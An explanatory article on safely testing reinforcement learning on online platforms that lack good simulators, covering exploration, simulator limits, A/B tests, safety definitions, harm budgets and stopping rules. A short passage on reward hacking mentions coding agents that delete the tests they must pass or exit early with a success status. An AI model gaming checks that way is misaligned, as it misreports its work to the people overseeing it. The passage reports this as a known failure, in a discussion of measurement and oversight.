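# Testing reinforcement learning safely on digital platforms when no good simulator exists

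## What reinforcement learning is and what a simulator does for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, without being given the right answers beforehand. The program takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. Many of the actions it tries are bad, so researchers like to train it in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. A simulator is a second program that imitates the real setting.

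Online platforms also use reinforcement learning. A feed, shop or notification system chooses many times a day what to show someone, and a click or purchase supplies the score. A simulator for such a system would have to imitate people. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists recommender systems and smartphones among the cases where "there is rarely a good simulator". Without one, the program has to learn on the real system, where its errors affect users. The practical problem is how to test the program there without doing much damage.

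### The terms, on an invented news app

A hypothetical news app has 10 million users. Once a day, it sends each user one of five messages or nothing. This setup is close to real ones. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), who work at the services marketplace Thumbtack, describe a push-notification system that also chooses among five messages.

The state is what the app knows about a user when it makes a choice, such as the hour, the topics she reads, and how many of the last ten messages she opened. The actions are the six options. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. The reward is the number that training tries to increase, in this case 1 if the user opens the message and 0 if she does not. The policy now in production is the baseline policy, which any new policy has to outperform.

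This baseline gives each of the six options at least 10% probability in every state. The other five options therefore take up at least 50%, so the most likely option never gets more than 50%. Each option, including sending nothing, is assigned to at least about a million users a day. On an average day, 5% of users (500,000 people) open the message and 0.1% (10,000) unsubscribe. If nobody new signed up, unsubscribing at that rate would remove about 3% of users in a month and 31% in a year.

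Follow one user over time and you have a trajectory: Monday's state, action and reward, then Tuesday's, and so on until she unsubscribes or the record stops. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, keep one trajectory per user and add up its rewards r₁, r₂, … into a return:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

T is the number of visits. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a learner more far-sighted when γ is near 1. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over the trajectories the policy produces.

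A contextual bandit is the one-step case of reinforcement learning. The learner sees a state, picks an action and collects a reward, then treats the next decision as if it concerned a different user. Bandits are simpler to train and to check. But a bandit maximises clicks per visit, and as Theocharous and colleagues point out, a policy can get fewer clicks per visit but more per user, because its actions also affect how often people come back.

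Notifications show the weakness of counting only immediate results. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes work on Twitter's notifications, points out that a user may open a message the system sends, however low the chance, but can't open one it never sends. A policy that counts only today's opens will therefore always send a notification.

Counting future rewards can change which action is best. Suppose the news app sends a lurid headline once to a thousand users and gets 55 opens and 2.5 unsubscribes, where the usual choice would get 50 opens and 1 unsubscribe. A bandit with opens as its reward would choose the lurid headline. With γ = 0.99, however, a user who stays is worth about 4.5 future opens. This value is 0.99 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999), which counts 0.05 opens a day, reduced daily by the discount and by the 0.1% chance that the user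 leaves. The 1.5 extra unsubscribes therefore lose 6.8 future opens, more than the 5 gained, so the usual choice is better. At γ = 0.999, each unsubscribe loses 25 opens. The better choice depends on γ, and nobody can determine the right γ from a log.

### Exploration, and where the data come from

A learner that always takes the action that looks best never finds out about the others. Exploration means taking actions whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them. The simplest method picks an action at random with some small probability and otherwise takes the one that currently looks best. Exploring on people risks harming them, burdening them or causing them to disengage, as Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a survey of systems that act on humans. A user who deletes the app also ends her trajectory, so the learner gets no more data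 from her. The invented app explores a lot by the standards of real deployments. The later of the two deployments that Lee and colleagues report chose uniformly at random at least 10% of the time, which with five messages guarantees each one about a 2% chance of being chosen.

Exploration also produces data for evaluating other policies. The app can log each action with its propensity, the probability with which the policy in use chose it. In off-policy evaluation, analysts use these propensities to estimate from old data how a different policy would have done. They give more weight to the outcomes of actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did.

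The name reflects a distinction between two kinds of data. On-policy data come from the same version of the policy that is in training, and off-policy data come from any other. In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026), Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, illustrate what on-policy data lack. A shop that keeps to its usual order and sells out learns that customers bought every unit it stocked, but not whether a larger order would also have sold out. If demand for the larger order changes, the shop's records won't show it. Similarly, a news app that had stopped sending science stories to students would keep collecting good figures for its other messages, but it would not discover that the students had since become interested in science.

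### The three jobs of a simulator

Gazi and colleagues cite a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation, where it could explore on a large scale without damaging a real car. They attribute its success to a highly realistic simulator and to the rules of the problem staying the same between training and racing. Digital platforms usually have neither a simulator that realistic nor a problem that stays the same after training.

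A good simulator supplies training data, lets a policy make mistakes without affecting real users, and lets developers evaluate the policy before release. People tend to want a simulator to use few resources and be realistic, but these requirements mean something different for each of the three uses.

A simulator used for training should produce experience quickly, without taking up users' time. The news app makes one decision per user per day, so a year-long trajectory takes a year to collect, while a simulator can produce one almost at once. Simulated users should also respond as real ones would, both to the actions already in the records and to those the learner may come to favour. O'Brien and colleagues used Twitter's logs to build a simple model of users, in which the chance of opening a notification rises after a run of opened ones and falls after a run of ignored ones. But the logs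 came mostly from a policy that sent everything, so the researchers could not tell how much of this pattern the notifications had caused. They made the unknown share an adjustable parameter and computed policies for several values. The model was useful, but they had to test the policies on real users to find out which value to trust. With the parameter at 0.2, daily active users rose by 0.20% against the existing system; at 0.4 and 0.6, they fell by 0.34% and 0.22%. The daily cap on notifications also differed between these groups, so the parameter alone cannot explain the results.

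A simulator lets a learner make mistakes safely, because errors in it harm no one and a reset undoes them. On the live platform, no reset brings back 10,000 unsubscribed readers. To be faithful, the simulator must also penalize the mistakes that would do harm on the real platform. If simulated users never unsubscribe, the learner can't discover that its messages drive people away, and it goes live with the habit of always sending. Rare harms are hard to simulate because there is little data on them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect violations of safety limits to be very rare in a system's logs, so a simulator built from those logs has few examples to draw on. In the news app, one user in a thousand leaves on a given day, and presumably only some of those leave because of the message.

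For measurement, cheap means that a team can compare fifty candidate policies in an afternoon without showing any of them to anyone. Faithful can be a weaker demand than accuracy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proposes that a model is safe if it never reverses the true order of two policies. On this standard a simulator that doubled every open rate would be wrong and harmless, whereas one that left out unsubscribing would put always-send at the top. Formally, let T be the way the world responds to actions and T′ the simulator's version. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

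J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

The paper then proves that over large sets of policies such a reversal is essentially unavoidable, unless the simulator gets the whole order right or ranks nothing. The reversal may be tiny, or may involve two policies that nobody would deploy. But training searches for whatever scores highest in the simulator, so it tends toward behaviour that the simulator overrates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it as an ordinary bug when a policy learns behaviour that is impossible outside the simulator.

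Ranking policies in the right order is also not enough when a policy must stay within a limit, such as no more than 0.12% unsubscribes a day. Checking that limit requires an accurate estimate of the unsubscribe rate itself, so the sim-to-real gap matters. This gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs in the real setting. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) shows that a larger gap raises the bound on the real data needed to certify a policy as safe, and that no amount of data will certify an unsafe one. With a poor simulator, more of the measuring therefore has to be done on live users.

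A simulator can also become less accurate over time. The physics of a racing game does not change, but demand can, and Parikh and colleagues study what happens when it drifts after a simulator has been fitted to past sales. If the drift affects only an action that the policy never takes, refitting the simulator on the policy's own data does not correct it, and the accumulated loss grows with the square of the time the system runs.

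### Live tests, and rewards that mislead

When simulation cannot settle a question, the standard method is an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares outcomes. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than the noise is evidence that the version caused it. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a typical sequence of choosing candidate policies by evaluating them on logged data, then comparing them with the baseline policy in an A/B test on a percentage of users.

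Parikh and colleagues distinguish this kind of experiment from exploration in general. An experiment tries unusual actions only on a sample, for a period declared in advance, and leaves everyone else on the current policy, whereas exploration lets those actions reach everyone for as long as the system runs. They find the experiment preferable when trying a worse action does a lot of harm and the world may not have changed. Their evidence is a mathematical analysis and a simulation of vending machines, so it applies to news readers only by analogy, but the conditions fit a platform that can lose a user permanently.

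The conclusions from an A/B test depend on what it measures and how long it runs. In the 33-day Twitter experiment, sending every notification cut the share that users opened by 12 to 16%, but raised daily active users by 0.4 to 0.5%, a larger gain than O'Brien and colleagues reported for any far-sighted policy. A manager looking only at daily active users would have chosen to send everything. Checking how many users kept notifications switched on would have given no clear reason not to, because after 33 days no group differed significantly from the existing system on that measure.

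No simulator removes the problem of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted it to measure. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) mentions crude cases in which coding agents delete the tests they have to pass or exit early with a success status. In the news app, a message reading "Someone mentioned you" would get opens from people nobody had mentioned. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the problem to training against a compressed proxy for the objective. In the formal definition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes from earlier work, one policy is better than another by the written reward but worse by the intended one. This definition has the same form as the one for simulators, with two reward functions in place of two models of the world.

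A reward can also mislead in less obvious ways. The system that Lee and colleagues examined used a same-day signal as its reward because conversions, the outcome the business cared about, took up to 30 days to arrive. The signal looked sound because users who gave it converted more often. But ranking the five messages by this signal nearly reversed their order by conversion, with a rank correlation of about −0.8, so the reward favoured the messages that converted worst. Because there were only five messages, the researchers treat the correlation only as a warning. If the pattern held, a perfect simulator of same-day behaviour would only have led the system to the wrong messages sooner.

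For the news app, the work goes in roughly this order. Before anyone sees a new policy, the team decides how many unsubscribes it will accept and which guardrail metrics can stop the launch. Guardrail metrics are measures that must not get worse, whatever happens to the reward. The team then uses the logs to rule out weak candidates, since testing on old data puts no more users at risk. Next it uses simulators, but only for questions on which somebody has checked them against real behaviour. These include user simulators, which stand in for a person and react to what the app does. After that, the team tries the new policy on a small group, perhaps 10,000 people, of whom about ten would unsubscribe on any given day anyway. If the limits hold, it moves to larger shares of users with a check before each step, which is called a staged rollout. It keeps monitoring after the last step, because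 a reader who learns in March to ignore the app may not unsubscribe until June.

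## How a platform differs from a robot as a place to experiment

Research on reinforcement learning in the real world leans toward robots, a bias that *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron, 2021) lists among the field's gaps. To learn by trial and error without wrecking the robot, roboticists routinely train a policy in a simulator, then correct it on the real machine. A team with a news app might reasonably hope to do the same.

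Real trials take much longer on a robot than on a platform. In *SimEX* (2026), a study of a robot that stows plates and folds towels, five trials took about ten minutes, with a person resetting the scene after each one. At two minutes a trial, one robot working day and night would need 38 years to complete ten million. The invented news app makes ten million decisions in a day. This comparison somewhat overstates the app's advantage, because a robot trial contains many small decisions and a notification is only one. Real platforms also test on this scale. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, ran an experiment with around 12 million users in each group from 29 April to 26 June 2025.

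| | Robot | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| What a simulator can reproduce | Rigid bodies well, contact and soft materials poorly | The software exactly, people's reactions poorly |
| Cost and time of one real trial | Minutes, plus a person to reset the scene | Almost nothing; seconds if only the click counts, weeks if retention does |
| Trials in parallel | One per robot | Millions, but none can start again from the same point |
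| What breaks | Joints, motors, objects, sometimes a person nearby | Attention, trust, habits |
| Undoing a mistake | Repair the robot, put the object back | Restore the old code; users have still seen what they saw |
| Who bears the mistake | Mostly the laboratory that owns the robot | Mostly users, who seldom know about the test |
| How quickly the setting changes | Slowly, through wear and temperature | Daily, with the news, the season and the system's own past actions |

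Garau-Luis and colleagues name recommender systems, alongside self-driving cars, as settings where many learners can collect experience at once, which is an advantage. A robot simulator can restart a thousand copies of the robot from exactly the same position. A platform cannot repeat a trial this way, because each of its ten million users is a different person who gets Monday's message only once.

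### From the physics engine to the real machine

A robot simulator is built around a physics engine, a program that stores the mass, shape and friction of each object and calculates in small time steps how the objects move when the motors apply force. Graphics chips can simulate thousands of robots at once, and the learner gathers experience from all of them.

Nobody knows the real robot's friction or mass distribution exactly, so roboticists vary them. In domain randomisation, each simulated robot gets slightly different physics, and training looks for the policy π that does best on average:

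maximise over π: E_{ξ∼P} [ J_ξ(π) ]

Here ξ is one setting of the physical parameters, P is the distribution from which the simulator draws them, and J_ξ(π) is the policy's value under that setting. Researchers hope the real robot's parameters fall within that distribution's range. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) stress in their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that the simulator need not match reality in every detail. A policy can transfer well if it tolerates the differences.

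This kind of training has become very fast. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots to walk in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. They randomised mass, friction, motor controller settings and the delay before a command takes effect, and shoved the simulated robots every five to ten seconds, or every one to three in the harshest version. The reward had fewer than ten terms, while earlier work often used more than twenty. In a separate, larger set-up, they trained a humanoid to copy human movements, and the real robot completed a dance lasting more than two minutes. They present the real-robot results as demonstrations and give no success rates, so the paper is better evidence of speed than of reliability.

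Speed matters because the first policy usually fails somewhere. The team tries it on the robot, sees what the simulator got wrong, changes the simulator and trains again. Seo and colleagues describe repeating this cycle until the policy is reliable. That is much easier to tolerate when each round takes fifteen minutes rather than several hours.

The policy can also keep learning on the real robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three real robots. One was an arm that had learned in simulation to pick up a cube. In reality, it found the cube but often failed to grasp and lift it, mainly because the simulator had modeled the contact between gripper and cube inaccurately and because real camera images looked different from simulated ones. After about ten minutes of further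 training on the real robot, including resets, the arm succeeded almost every time.

Training on the machine can also ruin a policy that was nearly good enough. The learner has two parts: a set of estimates of how much reward each action will bring, and a policy that shifts toward the actions with high estimates. The estimates come from the simulator, and some of them are too high for the real robot. Following them leads the robot into situations where the estimates are even less accurate, which produces more errors. As and colleagues prevented this by changing the policy more slowly and only once for every 20 updates of the estimates. In their approximation, M updates multiply the error in the estimates by at most qᴹ, for some q below 1. With q = 0.9, 20 updates leave at most about 12% of the error. When they updated both parts at the same pace, none of the three robots improved.

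They also found that a policy's simulator score can be a poor guide to how it performs on a real robot. They trained one policy for a four-legged robot on 128 randomised simulated copies of the robot and another on 8,192. The two policies did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot, the one trained on 128 copies was less stable and earned much less reward.

### Contact, cloth and people

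To check a simulator, roboticists can score the same policies in simulation and in reality and compute the correlation. *F4R* (2026) reports this for 24 policies on eight tasks and finds a correlation of 0.76, which is high enough to be useful. For individual tasks the gap can still be huge. The best policy for hanging up a cup succeeded in 80% of real trials and 20% of simulated ones, so a team with a pass mark of 50% in simulation would have thrown it away. The simulator did put the three cup-hanging policies in the right order. (Each real figure rests on only 20 trials.)

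The gap between simulated and real performance also depends on the robot. In *RESET* (2026), programs that researchers had refined in simulation succeeded in 223 of 280 real trials. Two fixed-base robots succeeded in 91% of real trials against 97% in simulation, and 95% against 96%. A humanoid succeeded in 33%, against 84% in simulation on the same tasks.

Contact is a large part of the difficulty. Real materials deform under pressure, and surfaces stick, slip and separate. Simulators replace this with points and springs to save computing time, and Aljalbout and colleagues list unstable grasps and unrealistic motion among the results. The problem is worse with cloth. *SimWeaver* (2026) calls contact between robots and thin fabric a major obstacle, since a simulated gripper may pass through the cloth, which a real one cannot do. To address this, it switches off the cloth's collisions with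 itself in a small zone around each jaw, which makes the training data more usable even though the physics is less complete.

Real trials can correct much of what a simulation gets wrong. *SimEX* tested two methods on three physical tasks, including folding a towel. A method that went straight from simulation to the robot succeeded in 2 of 30 trials. The paper's own method, which could adjust after five real trials per task, succeeded in 26.

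Robot simulators model people poorly for a different reason. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually reduce humans to simplified agents with fixed patterns of movement and a few basic reactions, and that a policy may learn to exploit these wrong assumptions. This is a minor problem for an arm that picks up cubes, but a major one for a news app, because people are nearly its whole environment.

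### The part of a platform that nobody can copy

In one respect platforms are easier to simulate than robots. A team can copy its own software exactly, down to the last line, which no roboticist can do with a gearbox. The trouble lies in the transition function, the rule that gives the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s. For the news app it splits into two factors:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_y p(y | s, a) · 1[s′ = f(s, a, y)]

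Here y is what the user does, such as opening the message or unsubscribing. The function f is the app's bookkeeping, such as adding one to a counter or removing a name from a list, and the bracket equals 1 when f gives s′ and 0 otherwise. The team has f on its own servers. The other factor, p(y | s, a), is the probability that a person in state s responds to action a by doing y. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has said that the computer is easier to simulate than the person using it.

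That person also has a state that the logs don't record. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists what a recommender system cannot observe: whether the user saw the recommendation, what she is thinking, and whether she ignored it because earlier ones were poor. If she doesn't open a message about the election, her phone may have been in another room, or she may be sick of the election. Sending a second message makes sense in the first case but does harm in the second.

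A team could randomise the simulated people, as roboticists randomise friction, but this helps only up to a point. O'Brien and colleagues varied a single unknown in their model of Twitter users and still needed live tests to choose between the values. Roboticists know from mechanics which quantities to vary, but psychology offers no comparable list for readers. If the simulation leaves out something that matters, such as a reader's memory of last week's misleading headline, varying everything else more widely won't help. Very wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that policies trained for the worst case tend to be overly conservative, so a notification policy that had to suit every imaginable reader would probably send almost nothing.

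The correction step is also harder to copy on a platform. After each real trial, *RESET* recovered the objects' starting positions from the first camera frame, rebuilt that layout in simulation and ran the same program there. The simulated and real runs had the same outcome, success or failure, in 95% of trials on one robot and 90% on another. A platform can replay its log, but the log does not contain the reader's mood or what she had just heard from a friend. Language models can now simulate the reader, but they have gaps of their own, which researchers have begun to measure.

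### Four clocks

A robot's action usually produces its result quickly. A few seconds after the gripper closes, the cube is in the air or on the floor. On a platform, some results arrive much sooner than others.

A learner rewarded for clicks gets feedback within seconds, and a team with fresh logs and automatic training can replace its policy several times a day. This speed makes platforms attractive for experiments and makes many problems easy to find. For example, a team can discover within hours that a message crashes the app or that nobody opens a headline.

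Retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, takes weeks. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects the experience of several companies, reports that changes to the ranking of social media content affect daily users with a half-life of around one month. Half-life here means the time until the measured effect reaches half its long-run size. If the effect follows the usual curve, the share visible after t days is

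1 − 2^(−t/30)

This gives 15% after one week, 28% after two weeks and 75% after two months. A week-long test would therefore need to detect an effect about a seventh of its final size, and a small loss of users could easily be mistaken for noise. Subscriptions make losses even harder to detect, because a user who renews every 30 days may not come up for renewal during the test.

Early results can also be misleading. Most participants in *Evaluating for the long term* agreed that effects often change in size after the first few days, as the novelty wears off. They disagreed on whether this changes many decisions, and one platform discards the first days of data. More seriously, according to the same report, Airbnb has found cases where the short-run and long-run effects had opposite signs.

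Habits and beliefs change over months. Holzleitner et al. (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, describe an A/B test in the mobile app of Aftenposten, a Norwegian newspaper. Personalization increased engagement, but they did not measure its effect on how many readers eventually leave, which they say needs a much longer observation period. A changed belief is harder to detect than a departure because it may leave no trace in the log, so someone would have to ask readers about their beliefs both before and after the test.

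Frequent policy updates make slow effects hard to trace. If the news app replaces its policy every six hours, a reader who gradually stops using it over 30 days has used 120 versions, and no analysis of her record can show which of them caused her to leave. To find out, the team would have to keep a group of users on one fixed version for the whole month and give up the quick updates it wanted for that group.

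### The nine challenges, sorted again

In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine challenges that hold reinforcement learning back in real systems, including robots and recommender systems. Their follow-up paper measured the effects of all but one, explainability, but only in simulations of a pole on a cart, a walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Leading algorithms of the time failed quickly even when the combined challenges were mild. No such measurements exist for platforms, so the comparison below relies on the two papers' examples and on argument.

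| Challenge (2019 order) | On a platform | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training from fixed logs | Easier | Logs are huge, though they cover only what earlier policies tried |
| Learning from limited samples | Easier for clicks, harder for rare or slow harms | Millions of clicks a day, few departures, each one slow to appear |
| Many possible states and actions | Usually harder | A catalogue may hold millions or billions of items; a robot arm has a handful of joints |
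| Safety constraints | Harder | Many limits concern rates across people, which no sensor reads at the moment of action |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Harder | The user's mind is hidden, and the system's own actions change it |
| Unclear or competing goals | Harder | Engagement, revenue, diversity and fairness pull apart |
| Explainability | Harder | Operators must account for effects on very many users |
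| Acting in real time | Easier | A late answer means a slow page; a late motor command can mean a fall |
| Delays | Harder | The true reward may take weeks |

Some of these markings depend on the product. The news app has six actions, fewer than most robots have. Even a large catalogue may be manageable, since Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that millions of related actions are much easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones. For example, data about one football story helps the learner with the next.

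The marking for safety constraints is more debatable. The 2020 paper's list of challenges for a recommender system omits limited samples and constraints. Omitting limited samples makes sense for clicks. Omitting constraints makes sense only if they resemble the limits on joint angles and contact forces that the 2019 paper sets for its humanoid. A controller can read a joint angle and stop the motor before the arm goes too far. Some platform limits work the same way, such as a cap of one message a day. But a limit of 0.12% unsubscribes a day applies to the whole population, so no single message violates it and a filter that checks each message before sending can't enforce it.

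### What a rollback restores

Digital experiments are often said to be safer than physical ones because a team can roll them back, and this is largely true. Restoring the previous version of a policy takes minutes and brings back exactly the old behaviour, whereas a robot damaged in a fall may never walk quite the same way again. The worst single accident is also usually less severe on a platform. A notification cannot directly injure anyone, while Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a badly transferred robot policy can endanger people nearby.

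But rolling back the code doesn't undo what users have already experienced. Suppose the news app tries a new policy on 100,000 people, and the policy raises daily unsubscribes from 0.10% to 0.15%, or about 50 extra people a day. If the team watches this number and stops after two days, it loses about 100 extra readers. If it looks only at monthly retention, it loses about 1,450. Cutting the rollback itself from an hour to a minute would save about two. Nearly all the harm happens before the team decides to roll back, so detecting the harm quickly matters much more than rolling back quickly.

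Some of those readers may come back if the app sends them a polite invitation. Others stay subscribed but have learned to dismiss its messages, so the restored policy has a slightly different audience than it had before the test. Unless someone removes the failed test's records from the logs, the next version trains on the reactions of annoyed people. And if the same users enter another experiment the following week, they will still be irritated, and the team may blame the wrong policy.

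A roboticist can reset an experiment by putting a dropped cube back in its starting position. The closest a platform can come is to recruit new users for the next test, which doesn't undo any effects on the first group. Before a test begins, the team chooses how many users to include and how long to expose them before someone checks the results.

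## Setting limits before anyone is exposed

How large and long a test can be depends on how much harm the team will accept, which depends on what the team means by a safe policy. Researchers use at least three similar-sounding definitions, but a policy can satisfy two of them and fail the third.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The most convenient definition for a company compares the new policy with the one it already runs. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, call a learner safe if its average reward never falls below that of the baseline policy π_b. After every round t,

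(1/t) Σᵢ r(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) ≥ (1/t) Σᵢ r(xᵢ, π_b(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the situation in round i, and π(xᵢ) is the action the policy takes there. Each user gets only one of the two actions, so the method can't observe both sides and estimates them from logged data. It switches policies only when the low end of the new policy's estimated range reaches the high end of the old one's. With Jagerman and colleagues' error setting, the chance of deploying a worse policy at any given check is at most 10%.

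This definition can be used without quantifying harm, but it assumes that the baseline's own actions carry no risk. If the current app already drives readers away, a new policy that drives them away just as fast counts as safe. The definition also covers only the reward, so if the reward counts only opens, a policy that increases both opens and unsubscribes still counts as safe.

Another approach is to count harm separately and put a ceiling on it. Each step then has a cost c as well as a reward, and the expected total must stay below a fixed number d:

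J_C(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Researchers call this set-up a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a version with several costs, each with its own ceiling. For the news app, c could be 1 on the day a user unsubscribes and 0 otherwise. The ceiling has to be low enough to rule something out. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) points out that if no step can cost more than 1, a ceiling equal to the number of steps forbids nothing. It also assumes that the learner starts with a policy whose cost is known and strictly below the ceiling, because the learner has no other way at first to tell what is costly. On a platform, the baseline policy can usually be this starting policy if somebody has measured its cost.

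A ceiling on expected cost does not protect each user. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a single trajectory may cost more than the ceiling, d, even when the constraint holds. The paper guarantees, with a minimum probability, that the average cost stays under the ceiling for every policy tried during learning. A reader could easily mistake the guarantee's wording, "with probability at least", for a promise to individual users.

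To protect individuals, a team can limit the probability of a very bad outcome:

P(C > b) ≤ ε

C is the total cost to one user, b is the level that counts as very bad, and ε is the share of users for whom the team will tolerate a cost that bad. Limiting this share ignores how far above b the cost goes. Conditional value-at-risk instead averages the cost among the worst-off users, for example the worst 5%. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) lists it among the measures in existing benchmarks, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that it can replace the expected cost in the constraint.

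Suppose the news app's team worries about messages that arrive at night. The baseline policy gets 1.5 opens per user per month. The team will accept an average of one night message per user per month, and it wants at most one user in a thousand to receive more than ten. Here are three invented policies:

| Policy | Opens per user | Night messages per month | No worse than baseline? | Average at most 1? | At most 0.1% of users above 10? |
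|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 1.4 | One for half the users, none for the rest | No | Yes (0.5) | Yes |
| Noisy | 1.8 | Three for everyone | Yes | No (3) | Yes |
| Selective | 1.7 | Twenty for 2% of users, none for the rest | Yes | Yes (0.4) | No (2%) |

A learner could easily arrive at the selective policy. Parents of newborns are awake at three in the morning and open what they receive, so the learner sends them more. Among 10 million users, 2% is 200,000 people. The noisy policy sends more than seven times as many night messages in total, but the worst-off 5% of users receive an average of 3 under that policy and 8 under the selective one.

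### When the average holds and a group does not

A robot's average harm is calculated over repeated runs of the same machine, so its owner gets the good runs along with the bad ones. A platform averages over different people, so a reader whose phone wakes her at night gets no benefit from other readers sleeping undisturbed.

The same problem affects the ceiling of 0.12% unsubscribes a day. Say the app tests a policy on 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 have recently lost their jobs. The policy finds that stories about layoffs get opens from this group and sends them one every day. Their unsubscribe rate rises from 0.1% a day to 1.5%, while everyone else's falls to 0.08%. The overall rate is then

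0.02 × 1.5% + 0.98 × 0.08% ≈ 0.11%

which is under the ceiling. In a week, about 200 of the 2,000 leave, where the baseline policy would have lost 14.

A limit on very bad outcomes doesn't help here. A user can unsubscribe only once, so her probability of unsubscribing equals her expected number of unsubscribes. The team needs a separate ceiling for the group, which the version with several costs allows. But the team has to think of the group beforehand, and the app may not know who has lost a job, which many readers would prefer. The team can't check every possible group either. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce more than a million combinations, so in a test with 100,000 people most combinations would contain nobody. In practice, a team picks a few groups it has reason to worry about, such as new users, minors and people who already get many messages, and accepts that it may miss others.

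### The written plan

A definition of safety is of little use in a test until someone turns it into instructions. The plan for the news app might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | No messages between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.; at most one a day; no claim that somebody mentioned the reader unless somebody did |
| Guardrail metrics | Unsubscribes at most 0.12% a day, overall and among new users; no rise in complaints |
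| Harm budget | 1,400 extra unsubscribes |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the budget runs out, or after any day with more than 150 unsubscribes, where the baseline would bring about 100 |
| Way back | Staff switch their own accounts to the new policy and back before launch, and check which messages arrive |
| Who may stop it | The editor on duty, without asking the product team; a named deputy at night |

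A ban on specific actions is the strongest limit because it needs no statistics. A filter outside the learner checks each message and blocks any that are forbidden, whatever reward the learner predicts for them. The log must record what the user received and the probability of that outcome after filtering. If it records the message the learner selected before filtering, later estimates from those data will be wrong.

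Guardrail metrics work less directly. If getting more opens means accepting more unsubscribes, a learner that maximises opens while keeping the unsubscribe rate under 0.12% will tend to end up at 0.12%. The team should therefore set the ceiling at a rate it would accept every day, rather than one it would treat as an emergency.

The harm budget is the total damage the team accepts from the test, fixed before the test starts. For 100,000 people and 7 days, with unsubscribes at worst rising from 0.1% to 0.3% a day, the sum is

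100,000 × 7 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 1,400

The exact figure is 1,383 rather than 1,400, because people who have left cannot leave again. If that is too many, the team can shrink the test. With a limit of 500, it can include about 36,000 people for a week or 100,000 people for two and a half days. Either option makes a small effect harder to detect.

The weak point in this calculation is the 0.3%. Nobody has measured the worst a new policy can do, so the team has to guess, perhaps by taking the worst rate from its earlier failed tests and adding a margin. The stopping rule protects users if the guess is too low. At a rate of 1% a day, about 1,000 people would unsubscribe on the first day, far more than the 150 that the rule allows. The test would therefore end after one day, with about 900 extra losses, which is still within the budget. (Checking every day also raises the chance of stopping a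 harmless test by accident, which the threshold has to allow for.)

Losses allowed under per-test budgets can also add up to more than a team realizes. A team that runs fifty such tests a year has accepted up to 70,000 extra losses, so it makes sense to set a yearly budget and let each test draw on it. The budget also counts only unsubscribes, which leaves out readers who keep the app but no longer believe its headlines.

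The last entry in the plan lets the editor on duty stop the test, because people find it hard to stop their own project. Opens may be up 10% on the third day, and the person who built the policy can think of several reasons why the unsubscribes are temporary. The editor has no stake in the result, and she can stop the test without proving that the policy caused the harm.

### What users were told

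The company sets all of these limits. The people in the test have usually agreed only to the terms of service, which is why two well-known experiments caused an outcry.

In January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users for one week. It hid some of their friends' posts containing positive words from one group, and some containing negative words from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy at sign-up as informed consent. Two of the researchers had ties to Cornell University, whose review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal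 later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

The study's effect was small on average, at one word in a thousand, but an average over very large groups is compatible with a much stronger effect on a few people, such as those who were already depressed. A plan with a group ceiling would at least have required someone to ask about those people.

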